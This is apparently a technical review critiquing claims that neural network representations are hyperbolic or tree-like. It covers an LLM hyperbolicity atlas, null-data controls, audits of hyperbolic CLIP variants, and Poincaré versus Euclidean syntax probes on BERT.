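The largest set of such measurements on language models is a hyperbolicity atlas from September 2026. It contains 818,904 measurements from ten open-weight models, each for one prompt at one layer. The prompts came from four test sets covering mathematics, programming, common sense and factual questions. For each prompt, the atlas compares the hidden states of its tokens, so a low value would mean that the distances between tokens in a single text are tree-like, not that the model holds a taxonomy of concepts.

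In the atlas, values are high in the middle layers and often fall in the last ones. Training affects these values, but model size has little effect. On 50 programming prompts, the median in the final layer was 0.665 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 0.422 for the version trained on code, and the code model had the lower value for every prompt. The difference persisted for most of the programs the two models then wrote.

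These numbers cannot be the statistic that the atlas describes. It specifies Euclidean distances divided by the diameter, so no value should exceed 0.293, or 0.586 if δ is doubled. Medians in the atlas go up to 0.996, and even the final-layer figure of 0.665 is too high. The limit applies to every set of four points, so the excess can't come from how the sets were sampled, the number of tokens or the choice of prompts.

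Several mistakes could produce numbers of this size. For example, using squared distances would raise the limit for the doubled value to exactly 1. Dividing by something smaller than the diameter might also raise it. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* uses squared distances in one of its measures and states that this makes the result only descriptive. We can only guess whether something similar happened in the atlas.

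The pattern by depth is also puzzling. When one component holds more than 90 per cent of the variance, as in layers of Pythia-160M, the activations lie close to a line, so a correctly computed δ should be low. If the middle layers of the ten models are similar, they should look more tree-like than the other layers, not less.

The differences between models may still reflect something real, since the contrast between the two Qwen models persisted with cosine distance and with vectors of equal length. But until someone identifies the quantity, the atlas doesn't show that hidden states are close to a tree metric in some layers and far from one in others. Its control for what untrained networks would produce is also limited to one architecture with one random initialization, on two of the test sets.

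### Running the same method on null data

The most direct check is to repeat the procedure with the same settings on null data. The check's value depends on which properties the null data share with the activations.

Gaussian data with matched covariance are a good default null. The researcher draws as many vectors as there are activations from a normal distribution with the activations' mean and covariance, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The null data have the same dominant directions and roughly the same spread of distances as the activations, but no separate clusters. If the real activations give a δ or a layout error well outside the range of the 100 null results, near-equidistance alone does not explain the result. The comparison is somewhat conservative, because a strong hierarchy also affects the covariance, which the null data share.

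Shuffling each coordinate separately across inputs is easier and preserves extreme values, but it destroys the correlations between coordinates. This raises the effective number of directions m and tends to make the points closer to equidistant. Shuffled data can therefore have a lower δ than the real activations, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the activations contain no hierarchy.

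Shuffling the points' labels tests whether their positions agree with a known taxonomy better than chance. It can't show whether the tree-like shape came from the method, because shuffling the labels leaves the layout unchanged.

Flat and spherical layouts are useful controls if they have the same number of dimensions, the same loss and an equally careful choice of scale. They can reveal that a hyperbolic layout is misleading for lattices and cubes, but not for stars, which hyperbolic space fits better than either alternative. A comparison of geometries therefore also needs null data. Miller and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhou and Sharpee that infers a dataset's geometry by comparing hyperbolic and flat errors, and any such inference from high-dimensional data needs null data too.

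Repeating the layout with different random seeds shows which features are stable. The comparison should use the distances between points, or positions after the best possible alignment, because two runs may differ only by a rotation or translation. On several graphs, Miller and colleagues found no significant benefit from a carefully prepared start over a random one. Their result concerns how well the layouts fit, but two layouts can fit equally well with their points in different places. For example, 100 equidistant points fit equally well in any order around the ring. If a cluster of related words is in a different branch on each run, the branches are weak evidence of structure in the data.

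The last check is to fit the layout to 80 per cent of the distances and predict the rest. With 100 points there are 4,950 distances, so 80 per cent is more than enough to fit a two-dimensional layout, which has 197 adjustable numbers after allowing for rotation and translation. If a hyperbolic layout predicts the held-out distances better than a flat one, it has captured something about the data beyond the pairs it was fitted to.

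Even then, the hyperbolic layout should be compared with more than a flat layout. For the Gaussian vectors, guessing 90.5 for every pair gives a typical error of 1.1 per cent, while the ring of radius 35, after rescaling, has an error of about 2.5 per cent. A flat layout would do far worse than both. A stronger baseline is a star with branches of different lengths, which assigns each point one number and predicts the distance between two points as the sum of their numbers. A hyperbolic layout that fits no better than this star gives evidence of a centre but not of groups or levels.

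## Hyperbolic pictures of trained networks and an audit of what they show

Most hyperbolic pictures of neural networks come from networks whose training rewarded hierarchy, so they can't show whether networks form hierarchies without that reward. Testing this requires hyperbolic pictures of networks trained on ordinary objectives, and researchers have published very few. But they have tested one family of hyperbolic networks closely enough to say how much of its apparent hierarchy depends on hyperbolic space.

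### Rings that the training loss requires

*H2EM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to recognize combinations of a state and an object, such as *sliced apple*, including combinations missing from the training images. The network builds on CLIP, a widely used model that places images and captions in a shared space. Its vocabulary has three levels: broad categories such as *fruit*, which a language model proposed; single words such as *sliced* and *apple*; and the combinations. The exponential map puts CLIP's features into hyperbolic space, and one of the training losses encodes this hierarchy.

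The loss gives each parent p a cone that opens away from the centre, and it penalizes any child outside the cone. The half-angle of the cone is

ω = arcsin( 0.2 / (√c · ‖p‖) ),

where ‖p‖ is the parent's length in Lorentz coordinates. If α is the angle at the parent between the outward direction and the direction to the child, the penalty is max(0, α − ω).

The cone's half-angle is never more than 90 degrees, so if a child lies inside the cone, the triangle formed by the centre, the parent and the child has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the parent. The side from the centre to the child is opposite that angle, so it is the longest. Whenever a pair satisfies the loss, the child is therefore further from the centre than its parent.

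After training, Li and colleagues plotted the lengths of 2,000 text embeddings and drew a HoroPCA map of 200. The embeddings formed roughly concentric groups, with broad categories nearest the centre, single words further out and combinations furthest out. Li and colleagues attribute this to the taxonomic loss, and the triangle argument supports that explanation. The plots are good evidence that the loss worked as intended, but they show only a depth ordering, so *sliced apple* could sit on the outer ring and still be closer to *dog* than to *apple*.

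The obvious control is a plot of the same network trained without the taxonomic loss. Li and colleagues trained this version, and it was nearly as accurate. On one benchmark, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on familiar and new combinations was 40.8 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for the full network. But they plot only the full network, so we can't tell how much of the ordering would have appeared without that loss.

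An appendix compares the hyperbolic embedding with a flat one. In the flat embedding, the broad categories lie further from the centre than the words below them, which Li and colleagues call definitive proof that flat space fails to preserve the hierarchy. But the two plots measure distance from the centre differently. The hyperbolic plot uses the length of the vector, with the origin as the centre. The flat plot uses 0.5(1 − ⟨t, root⟩), where the root, or centre, is the embedding closest to all the others. For vectors of length 1, which CLIP normally uses, this distance depends only on angle, so the plot would not show any ordering by length in the flat network.

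### What the other pictures embed

*HyperAlign* (2026) has a similar problem. It fine-tunes CLIP to score how well AI-generated images match their prompts, then compares plots of the image features. It uses t-SNE to plot the original CLIP features and a flat fine-tuned version, and CO-SNE to plot the hyperbolic version. Only the CO-SNE plot has distinct rings, with poor matches near the centre and good ones near the edge. But CO-SNE preserves each point's distance from the origin and t-SNE doesn't, so the flat features could be ordered by length in the same way without the t-SNE plots showing it.

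The training loss also used narrower cones for images with higher human ratings, so the ratings that colour the rings had already helped shape the features. *HyperAlign* interprets the radius as running from abstract to specific concepts. But a poor match to a prompt isn't a more abstract concept than a good match, so at most the radius orders the images by quality.

Li, Wu and colleagues (*Geometry-aware Distance Measure for Diverse Hierarchical Structures in Hyperbolic Spaces*, 2025) embed image features and train a hyperbolic distance that adapts to each pair of images. One of their tasks is few-shot classification, where a network has to recognize a class from a handful of images. According to their abstract, the plots show clearer class boundaries and better separated prototypes (points that stand for whole classes). These findings are about how well classes separate, not about levels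 of a hierarchy. Each pair also gets its own curvature and projection, so distances in a single disk need not match the ones the classifier uses.

*Temporal Geometry of Deep Networks* (Moharil, 2026) embeds networks' weights rather than their activations. It turns the weights of a simple network at successive points in training into a series of graphs, then learns positions for these graphs in the Poincaré ball. The result may help explain how a network organizes itself during training, but it is not direct evidence of how the network represents concepts such as *dog* and *mammal*.

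*Evaluating Human-Machine Representational Alignment in Hyperbolic Space* (Márton, Sartzetaki and colleagues, 2025) compares distances without drawing a disk. Its data are 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The paper measures how often distances between last-layer image embeddings picked the same object as the person, for CLIP and two hyperbolic relatives, MERU and HyCoCLIP. On the test set, CLIP agreed 54.4 per cent of the time, MERU 54.6 and HyCoCLIP 54.5, while guessing would give 33.3. On a much larger set of judgements, HyCoCLIP led CLIP by about half a percentage point and MERU trailed slightly. None of the three models had trained on either set.

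Márton and colleagues also trained embeddings directly on the human judgements. The hyperbolic version reached 65.8 per cent and the flat one 64.7, with noise in the judgements setting a ceiling of 67.3. But the hyperbolic version had a sparsity penalty about 14 times weaker, which let it use more non-zero values per object and may explain the one-point gain.

### Networks trained without a hierarchical loss

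Apart from supervised probes, there are hardly any hyperbolic maps of activations from ordinarily trained language or vision models. Researchers usually plot these activations in Euclidean space. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, applied PCA and UMAP to GPT-2 and LLaMA. They found that GPT-2's positional embeddings form a helix and that activations at the first position of a sequence have unusually large norms. Both would be awkward to show in a Poincaré disk. A helix lacks the tree structure that the disk displays well, and the exponential map would send the first-position activations towards the edge, where a reader could easily mistake them for very specific concepts.

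Flat maps can also show nesting. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) uses PCA followed by t-SNE to plot activations from Llama-3.1-70B for prompts about the atomic numbers of 50 chemical elements, with 11 wordings for each element. At layer 50 of 80, the wordings for each element formed a small cluster, and these clusters formed larger groups. The small clusters are partly a product of the design, since the 11 wordings mean nearly the same thing. The larger groups are more interesting, but t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, so they need checking against distances between the original activations.

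*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), described earlier, covers ordinarily trained models. But it measures how tree-like the distances between hidden states are instead of drawing them, and its values are larger than its own definition allows. So there is very little published evidence on what a hyperbolic map of an ordinary network would look like.

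### An audit of hyperbolic vision-language models

We know far more about hyperbolic versions of CLIP. Kim and colleagues audited seven released checkpoints (saved trained models) of three designs. MERU adds an exponential map and a loss that pulls each image into its caption's cone, on the assumption that a caption is more general than any image it describes. HyCoCLIP also uses image regions and the phrases that describe them. PHyCLIP does the same but splits the space into 64 small hyperbolic spaces. Kim and colleagues also retrained all three designs on 13.1 million image–text pairs so they could change one setting at a time.

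The first check was the dimensionless radius, which the table lists for the released models. The averages are given as ranges because they vary with input type and model size.

| Design | Average dimensionless radius | Largest for any image |
|---|---|---|
| MERU | 0.173–0.279 | 0.292 |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.100–0.201 | 0.206 |
| PHyCLIP | 0.114–0.218 | 0.367 |

These values are Lorentz coordinates. The largest, 0.367, corresponds to a distance of 0.360 from the centre, or a Euclidean radius of 0.18 in the unit disk. The exponential map stretches lengths there by only 2.2 per cent. A plot that spreads these images across the whole disk must have enlarged them first, so it looks more hyperbolic than the model is.

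The distances between points are also almost the same as in flat space. In the medium-sized MERU and HyCoCLIP models, the median ratio of hyperbolic to flat distance was between 0.998 and 0.999. Curvature can therefore have had very little direct effect on how these models picked the odd one out in Márton and colleagues' study.

All the released models had the lowest curvature that their settings allowed, usually 0.1. To see where the curvature would settle, Kim and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.001 in some of the retrained models. HyCoCLIP's curvature fell to 0.009, but its vectors became about three times as long, so its dimensionless radius hardly changed (0.202 before, 0.195 after). MERU's radius fell from 0.297 to 0.178. HyCoCLIP's geometry was almost the same as before, although its curvature alone would suggest that it had become ten times flatter. Its retrieval scores on one benchmark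 rose by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

### Cones that accept almost any match

The cone formula partly explains the low curvature. For a parent of length 1, the cone's half-angle is 11.5 degrees at curvature 1, 39 degrees at 0.1, and the maximum of 90 degrees at 0.04. Lowering the curvature therefore widens the cones and removes violations, even if the network has learned nothing about which concepts are more general.

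Kim and colleagues measured this pressure in six training runs of MERU and HyCoCLIP. The cone loss pushed the curvature down at every step until the curvature reached its limit. Without the cone loss, the curvature still reached the limit, but after about 10,000 steps instead of about 7,400. In these runs, the images briefly occupied a strongly curved region, with a dimensionless radius of up to 1.6 or 1.7, before shrinking to about 0.34 by step 11,000. So the cone loss speeds up the flattening but isn't the only cause. The researchers don't establish what makes the vectors shrink, but they suggest weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, as one possibility.

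In the finished models, the captions' cones are open to the full 90 degrees or very nearly. In almost flat space, a cone that wide contains every image for which

R cos θ ≥ r,

where R is the image's length, r the caption's length and θ the angle between them. With r = 0.173 and R = 0.279, the two ends of MERU's range in the table, any image within about 52 degrees of the caption's direction is inside.

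This makes a low violation rate weak evidence of a hierarchy. Among the retrained models with the usual curvature limit, only 0 to 0.4 per cent of images fell outside their caption's cone in HyCoCLIP and 2.7 to 5.1 per cent in MERU. Images were usually much more likely to fall inside their own caption's cone than inside a random caption's, but the part of the loss that matches images with captions could produce this difference by pulling each image and its caption into a similar direction.

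### Similar angles without radial depth

Distances in hyperbolic models also correlate better with distances in a taxonomy, which looks like another advantage, but angles alone can produce such a correlation. For example, *dog*, *whale*, *owl* and *penguin* could lie on a circle at 0, 20, 90 and 110 degrees. The tree distance is 2 within the mammals and within the birds, and 4 between a mammal and a bird. If we measure the distance between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, the correlation with tree distance is 0.91, although all four words are equally far from the centre. Moving *whale* along its radius, almost to the centre or out to the edge, doesn't change the correlation, because cosine ignores length.

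The example sorts concepts into groups but not levels, so it doesn't indicate where *mammal* should go or that it is more general than *dog*. Evidence about angles can support the claim that related concepts lie together, but a claim about levels also needs evidence about radius.

Kim and colleagues separated the contributions of angle and vector length for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images. They first predicted the WordNet distance between each pair of classes from cosine distance alone, then added the difference in vector length as a second predictor. The table gives the results for the medium-sized released models.

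| Model | Correlation of cosine distance with WordNet distance | Variance explained by cosine | Extra variance explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.370 | 13.7% | – |
| MERU | 0.489 | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.465 | 21.7% | 0.1% |
| PHyCLIP | 0.456 | 20.8% | 0.0% |

CLIP's released vectors all have the same length, so length can't add anything. The hyperbolic models correlate better with the taxonomy, but the advantage is already present in the angles. The highest correlation in the audit, 0.508, came from HyCoCLIP retrained with the lower limit, whose curvature had fallen to about 0.009.

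This result undermines the taxonomy correlation as evidence for radial depth, but it doesn't show that radial depth is absent. The 100 classes are all specific, such as types of animal or vehicle. A model that encoded depth perfectly would put equally deep classes at the same radius, so differences in length would explain little or nothing.

The hyperbolic models had mixed results in a retrieval test with broader concepts. Kim and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the classes under a WordNet concept and searched for matching images. For the broader concepts, medium-sized HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP models scored an average precision of about 0.33 to 0.34, while CLIP and MERU scored 0.18 to 0.19. If hyperbolic geometry were responsible for the gain, MERU, which is also hyperbolic, should have improved too. Unlike MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP train on image regions and phrases, which is a more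 likely source of the gain, though the audit didn't isolate its effect.

### Testing the radius against shuffled pairs

The direct test of radial depth pairs each CIFAR-100 class with its superclass and counts how often the specific class has the longer vector. Prompts for specific classes might produce longer vectors for an unrelated reason, such as word count, so Kim and colleagues shuffled the superclasses among the classes 10,000 times and compared the true count with the shuffled counts.

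None of the released hyperbolic models put true pairs in the right order significantly more often than shuffled pairs. The largest difference, about 5 percentage points in a large PHyCLIP model, was in the wrong direction. In the retrained medium-sized models, no positive result appeared in all three random starts. Ordinary CLIP, measured before its vectors are scaled to equal length, passed the detection threshold at one of its three sizes, so a single positive result would have been weak evidence.

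The shuffling test can miss a clean separation of levels, which matters for plots with rings. Suppose every superclass has length 1 and every specific class has length 2. All the true pairs are then in the right order, but so are all the shuffled pairs, so the test finds no difference. It detects only a parent–child relation beyond a depth ordering, and even a perfect set of H2EM's rings could fail it. In the medium-sized released models, though, the raw rate of correct order was only between 35 and 61 per cent, so there was no clean separation of levels for the shuffling to hide.

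The test could also have missed effects smaller than about 13.5 percentage points, the excess it needed in simulations to detect a planted signal 80 per cent of the time. The true effect could therefore be larger than the observed maximum of 5 points.

A more specialized test did find that, in the medium-sized MERU model, specific classes had slightly longer vectors than general ones within the same branch of the taxonomy, after correcting for prompt length. The test found no such difference in HyCoCLIP or PHyCLIP, and it lacked the statistical power to show whether MERU's vector lengths add any information beyond its angles.

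Kim and colleagues also compared 935 captions of whole images with captions of regions inside them, a relation close to the one HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were trained on. In all the hyperbolic models, the caption of the whole image tended to have the longer vector, and more often than with shuffled pairs. Caption length doesn't explain this, since CLIP before rescaling showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. After accounting for cosine distance, the difference in vector length explained at most 0.025 percentage points more of the variation in which captions belonged together in the medium-sized released models, and at most 0.23 in those retrained with the lower curvature limit. These models seem to carry some information about generality in their radius, but very little of it helps identify the right parent.

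A further test followed paths through WordNet from specific concepts towards general ones and looked up the nearest concept at each step. When the only candidates were the concept's own ancestors, all four models ordered them partly correctly but fell short of the threshold Kim and colleagues had set in advance for a usable hierarchy. When any concept in the taxonomy was a candidate, only one model passed even the lower threshold for a detectable ordering. A reader who follows a branch inward on a plot of such a model should therefore not expect to pass through the right ancestors.

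Kim and colleagues recommend that papers claiming this kind of hierarchy report the dimensionless radius, the width of the cones, the violation rates in both directions, the radial ordering relative to shuffled pairs, and how much length improves predictions of taxonomy distance over angle alone. The H2EM plots show vector lengths but not the dimensionless radius. Training could change the curvature, and the paper doesn't give its final value, so we can't tell whether the rings lie in a strongly curved region or an almost flat one.

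### Training the same models in flat space

If the models hardly use the curvature, removing it should make no difference. Byrman and colleagues tested this on versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and ARGENT trained on about three million captioned images. Removing the exponential map after training had almost no effect on classification, as described earlier, or on retrieval, where the average score changed by at most 0.23 percentage points. Removing the map also did not matter in the released versions of MERU and HyCoCLIP, which had trained on far more data.

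This doesn't rule out an effect during training. As Alvarado notes, a hyperbolic distance in the loss can change the gradients even when the finished features are nearly flat. Byrman and colleagues therefore also trained a flat version of each model from scratch, with the same data and flat equivalents of the losses. They did this for two sizes of each design, giving eight comparisons.

The flat version had a higher average classification score in six of the eight and a higher retrieval score in seven. On measures of how far wrong answers lie from the right one in WordNet, the flat models were ahead in 30 of 40 comparisons, behind in nine and tied in one. Byrman and colleagues don't conclude that flat space is better, since the differences were small and they trained each model only once.

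The radii matter more than the scores for interpreting the pictures. After the first tenth of training, the average distances of captions, images and regions from the centre were nearly the same in the flat models as in the hyperbolic ones, so a plot of radius would show the same bands for both.

*Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) compares models trained with and without the cone loss, which the H2EM paper does not do. Without the loss, captions and images lay at overlapping distances from the centre in both MERU and a flat counterpart. The bands therefore appear in both geometries, but only when the loss is present. They separate captions from images rather than levels of meaning such as *animal* and *dog*, because the designers chose to treat the caption-image distinction as a hierarchy.

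## Syntax probes: the Poincaré probe against the Euclidean probe

Hyperbolic maps of ordinarily trained networks are rare, but one group has probed BERT, an early transformer language model, for the grammatical hierarchy of sentences and compared a hyperbolic probe with a Euclidean one. BERT learned mainly by filling in missing words and was not trained on parse trees, so its training loss did not impose this hierarchy on its activations. The probes are trained on parse trees, however, so they might learn the trees instead of finding them in the activations.

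### The structural probe

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence, except the root, to the word it depends on. In *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*, an example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, *chef* is one step from *was*, while *store* is four steps away even though it comes right before *was*. A reader going by word order alone would think the store was out of food.

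Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these step counts in BERT's activations. Their probe is a single matrix B, and the distance it assigns to words i and j, with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, is given by

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

BERT stays fixed while training adjusts B to minimize

loss = Σₛ (1/nₛ²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)² |,

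where s runs over the sentences, nₛ is the number of words in a sentence and d_T is the number of steps in its tree. For a new sentence, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of words and draws the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total length. The main score is the percentage of true links that this tree contains, ignoring their direction.

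A second probe learns a separate matrix B so that ‖Bh‖² matches a word's depth, which is its number of steps from the root. The word with the smallest ‖Bh‖² is the predicted root.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, supplied a mathematical reason: every tree fits exactly in flat space if squared distances are what has to match the step counts. Put the root at the origin, and place every other word one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to all the directions used so far. For *The dog chased cats*, this gives:

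| Word | Parent | Position | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *chased* | – | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| *dog* | *chased* | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| *cats* | *chased* | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| *the* | *dog* | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

The positions of *the* and *cats* differ by (1, −1, 1), whose squared length is 3, and the two words are three steps apart. The other five pairs also match, because each step on a path moves one unit in a new perpendicular direction, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance equals the number of steps. The squared length of each word's position is also the word's depth. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) uses the same construction for evolutionary trees.

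The construction needs one dimension per link, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. Coenen and colleagues add that random directions do nearly as well in a high-dimensional space, where any two of them are almost perpendicular, and they suggest such layouts as an alternative to hyperbolic ones. By the theorem, every sentence has a perfect layout, but one matrix may not be able to turn BERT's activations into that layout for every sentence. After Hewitt and Manning's probe, the average squared length of a link in BERT-large ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, whereas in a perfect layout it would always be 1.

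### The Poincaré probe

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, moved the output of the structural probe into the Poincaré ball. First, a matrix P reduces each activation h to 64 numbers. The exponential map then places the result in the ball:

p = tanh(‖Ph‖) · Ph/‖Ph‖.

Next, a second matrix Q acts on p through the hyperbolic version of matrix multiplication:

q = tanh( (‖Qp‖/‖p‖) · artanh‖p‖ ) · Qp/‖Qp‖.

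The Poincaré probe uses Hewitt and Manning's loss but replaces d_B(i, j)² with the squared hyperbolic distance d(qᵢ, qⱼ)². For depth, Chen and colleagues match each word's squared hyperbolic distance from the centre to its number of steps from the root of the parse tree.

The Poincaré probe was proposed because flat space has difficulty representing trees, but both probes square the distances, which removes that difficulty. Squaring also weakens the case for hyperbolic space, where long distances nearly add up along a path, as they do in a tree. In *The dog chased cats*, the path from *the* to *chased* goes through *dog* and has two steps of length 1. The probe matches squared distance to path length, so its target distance between *the* and *chased* is √2, not 2. The target distances are therefore square roots of tree distances and don't form a tree metric.

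The four words also fit exactly in hyperbolic space of curvature −1 with these square-root distances. They need three dimensions there too, so neither geometry has an advantage for this sentence.

The two geometries require different angles between branches. Suppose the root is at the centre and two words have the same depth but are on different branches from the root. Their directions have to be 90 degrees apart at any depth in flat space, but only about 82 degrees apart at depth 1, 75 at depth 2 and 64 at depth 4 in hyperbolic space. If BERT's activations don't fully separate the deeper branches, the Poincaré probe can tolerate this better. Unlike the hyperbolic vision-language models, the Poincaré probe also works in a region that is clearly curved, because a word at depth 4 should be 2 units from the centre.

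### Results on the Penn Treebank

Like Hewitt and Manning, Chen and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with annotated grammar. They also used embeddings from ELMo, an older recurrent language model. Its first layer, ELMo0, serves as a control because it represents each word without its context and so shouldn't encode any sentence trees. A second control contains only word order.

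| Embeddings | Links, flat | Links, Poincaré | Roots, flat | Roots, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 26.8% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Word order only | 48.9% | 45.7% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 85.1% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

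The Euclidean probe's scores match those Hewitt and Manning published for full-size matrices. For BERT-base, such a matrix has about 590,000 entries, while the Poincaré probe's P and Q together have about 53,000, so the Poincaré probe's higher scores didn't come from having more parameters. The larger matrix probably gave the Euclidean probe little advantage, since Hewitt and Manning found no improvement beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. The Poincaré probe also stopped improving at about 64 dimensions, and its lead was largest at low dimensions.

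The Poincaré probe did better than the Euclidean probe on longer sentences and found more of the links between words that are far apart. Chen and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to deeper syntax. When they varied the curvature, the scores peaked at about −1 and approached the Euclidean probe's as the curvature went to zero, as expected. Curvature matters here because the number of steps between words in the parse tree fixes the scale of the layout.

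Chen and colleagues also trained two-dimensional probes on BERT-base, each for distance and depth together, to draw trees directly in the disk. The Euclidean probe recovered 24.3 per cent of links, and the Poincaré probe recovered 38.7 per cent at curvature −0.1, 39.1 at −0.5 and 40.5 at −1.

In two dimensions, nearly all of the hyperbolic probe's gain was already present at curvature −0.1. At that curvature, a circle through words at depth 4 is only about 7 per cent longer than it would be in flat space. Hyperbolic space might be expected to help most in two dimensions, because a flat layout there can be exact only for sentences of up to three words, but such slight curvature seems unlikely to produce a 14-point gain by itself. The flat probe may have trained badly.

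All these two-dimensional scores are also lower than the 48.9 per cent from linking each word to the next. A reader who traces the links in such a drawing will therefore get more of them wrong than one who links neighbouring words.

### Tree drawings and sentiment

For their main drawings, Chen and colleagues trained a 64-dimensional probe on distance and depth together and projected the result to two dimensions with PCA. In the hyperbolic drawing of *it was a pretty wild day*, the root word *day* is at the centre, with the other words around it in order of depth. The Euclidean drawing looks less orderly.

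The depth ordering in the hyperbolic drawing is expected, because the loss trains each word's distance from the centre to match its depth. A comparison with the flat probe is fairer, because it had the same two training goals. The joint scores for BERT-base agree with the drawings. The Poincaré probe recovered 78.2 per cent of links and 88.6 per cent of roots, compared with 73.8 and 83.3 per cent for the flat probe. But PCA distorts hyperbolic distances, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the drawings themselves are weak evidence about the geometry.

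The same paper also uses the probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The probe has one point for positive sentiment and one for negative, and it classifies a sentence by its words' distances from the two. With trainable points, the Poincaré probe reached 84.9 per cent accuracy at layer 9 of BERT-base, and the Euclidean probe reached 81.7 per cent. At layer 10 the gap was only 0.7 percentage points.

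Chen and colleagues call this a hierarchy of polarity, but the labels contain no tree, depth ordering or parent–child relation. The three-point gain on this task therefore suggests that the probe's formula may help for reasons unrelated to trees.

### One linear map and a different distance formula

The second matrix adds nothing to what the probe can express. The exponential map makes artanh‖p‖ equal to ‖Ph‖, and p points in the same direction as Ph, so the formula for q reduces to

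q = tanh(‖QPh‖) · QPh/‖QPh‖.

That is the exponential map applied to QPh. Chen and colleagues note in a footnote that Q is theoretically redundant and that they kept it for numerical stability. The probe therefore consists of a single linear map M = QP, a fixed compression of lengths, and the hyperbolic distance formula.

In the depth probe, even the compression cancels out, because the exponential map only doubles distances from the centre. The squared distance for a word is therefore ‖2Mh‖², which is Hewitt and Manning's depth probe with B = 2M. At BERT-base layer 7, the Poincaré version identified the root in 91.3 per cent of sentences and the flat version in 88.0 per cent. Curvature can't explain that gap, so it must come from the size of the matrix or from differences in training.

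The distance probe is a different matter, because the compression changes distances between words in different directions. If Mhᵢ and Mhⱼ have lengths a and b and an angle θ between them, the hyperbolic distance d satisfies

cosh d = cosh 2a · cosh 2b − sinh 2a · sinh 2b · cos θ,

whereas the flat probe with B = 2M gives

d² = (2a)² + (2b)² − 2 · 2a · 2b · cos θ.

Training differences probably don't explain the gain in links. An appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper reports a flat probe with two consecutive linear maps, which can express no more than a single linear map can. It recovered 79.9 per cent of links on BERT-base, almost the same as Hewitt and Manning's 79.8. The other flat probes in that appendix have a standard nonlinear function between the two maps. The table gives the percentage of links recovered.

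| Embeddings | Flat, linear | Flat, ReLU | Flat, sigmoid | Flat, tanh | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| ELMo0 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Word order only | 48.3 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |

All three nonlinear flat probes scored slightly higher on BERT than the Poincaré probe, and all had the same correlation with tree distance (0.88). Hyperbolic distance is therefore not necessary for the gain, which weakens the inference that BERT's syntax may not be Euclidean. At most, the result suggests that one linear map followed by squared distance misses some of the syntax, and that many nonlinear functions could recover it.

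Chen and colleagues say that the geometry of BERT's syntax may be more similar to a Poincaré ball than to flat space, but that they can't conclude it is hyperbolic. The appendix doesn't support even the weaker claim very well, because its best score came from a flat output space.

### What the controls can show

"Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces" responds to the worry about nonlinearity by pointing out that the Poincaré probe doesn't do better on the controls. If the probe had simply become a better parser, it should also find more links in ELMo0, as the nonlinear Euclidean probes did. The Poincaré probe has the widest gap between BERT and ELMo0, at 57.9 points, compared with 54.7 for the sigmoid probe and 53.2 for the linear one. These results are the best argument for the Poincaré probe, and they make it likely that the extra links depend on information in BERT's activations. But the controls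 don't show that this information is arranged hyperbolically, because the sigmoid probe found at least as many links in the same activations.

The Poincaré probe's lower score on word order may not show that it is less prone to learning the task itself, either. Linking each word to the next scores 48.9 per cent, which any probe with access to word positions ought to reach. A trained Euclidean probe came close, with 48.3, but the Poincaré probe scored 45.7, which suggests that it has trouble reproducing a simple chain. When Chen and colleagues trained the probes on distance and depth together, the result for this control reversed, with 45.1 per cent for the Poincaré probe and 43.4 for the Euclidean one.

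Their table also omits Hewitt and Manning's two strongest controls. One averages the ELMo0 vectors of nearby words and scored 51.7 per cent with the Euclidean probe. The other runs the ELMo0 vectors through a recurrent network with random weights and scored 59.8 per cent. The second would be a harder test for the Poincaré probe, because its vectors mix information from the whole sentence even though the network has learned nothing about grammar.

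In another experiment in the same paper, hyperbolic output helped even though the embeddings contained no trees. Chen and colleagues added a GRU, a small recurrent network, so that the probe could combine information from several words. On ELMo0, the flat version recovered 68.4 per cent of links and the hyperbolic version 74.1. The GRU must have learned these trees from the training labels, so the 5.7-point advantage reflects the output space rather than the geometry of ELMo0. On ELMo's next layer, however, the flat version was ahead by 0.4 points.

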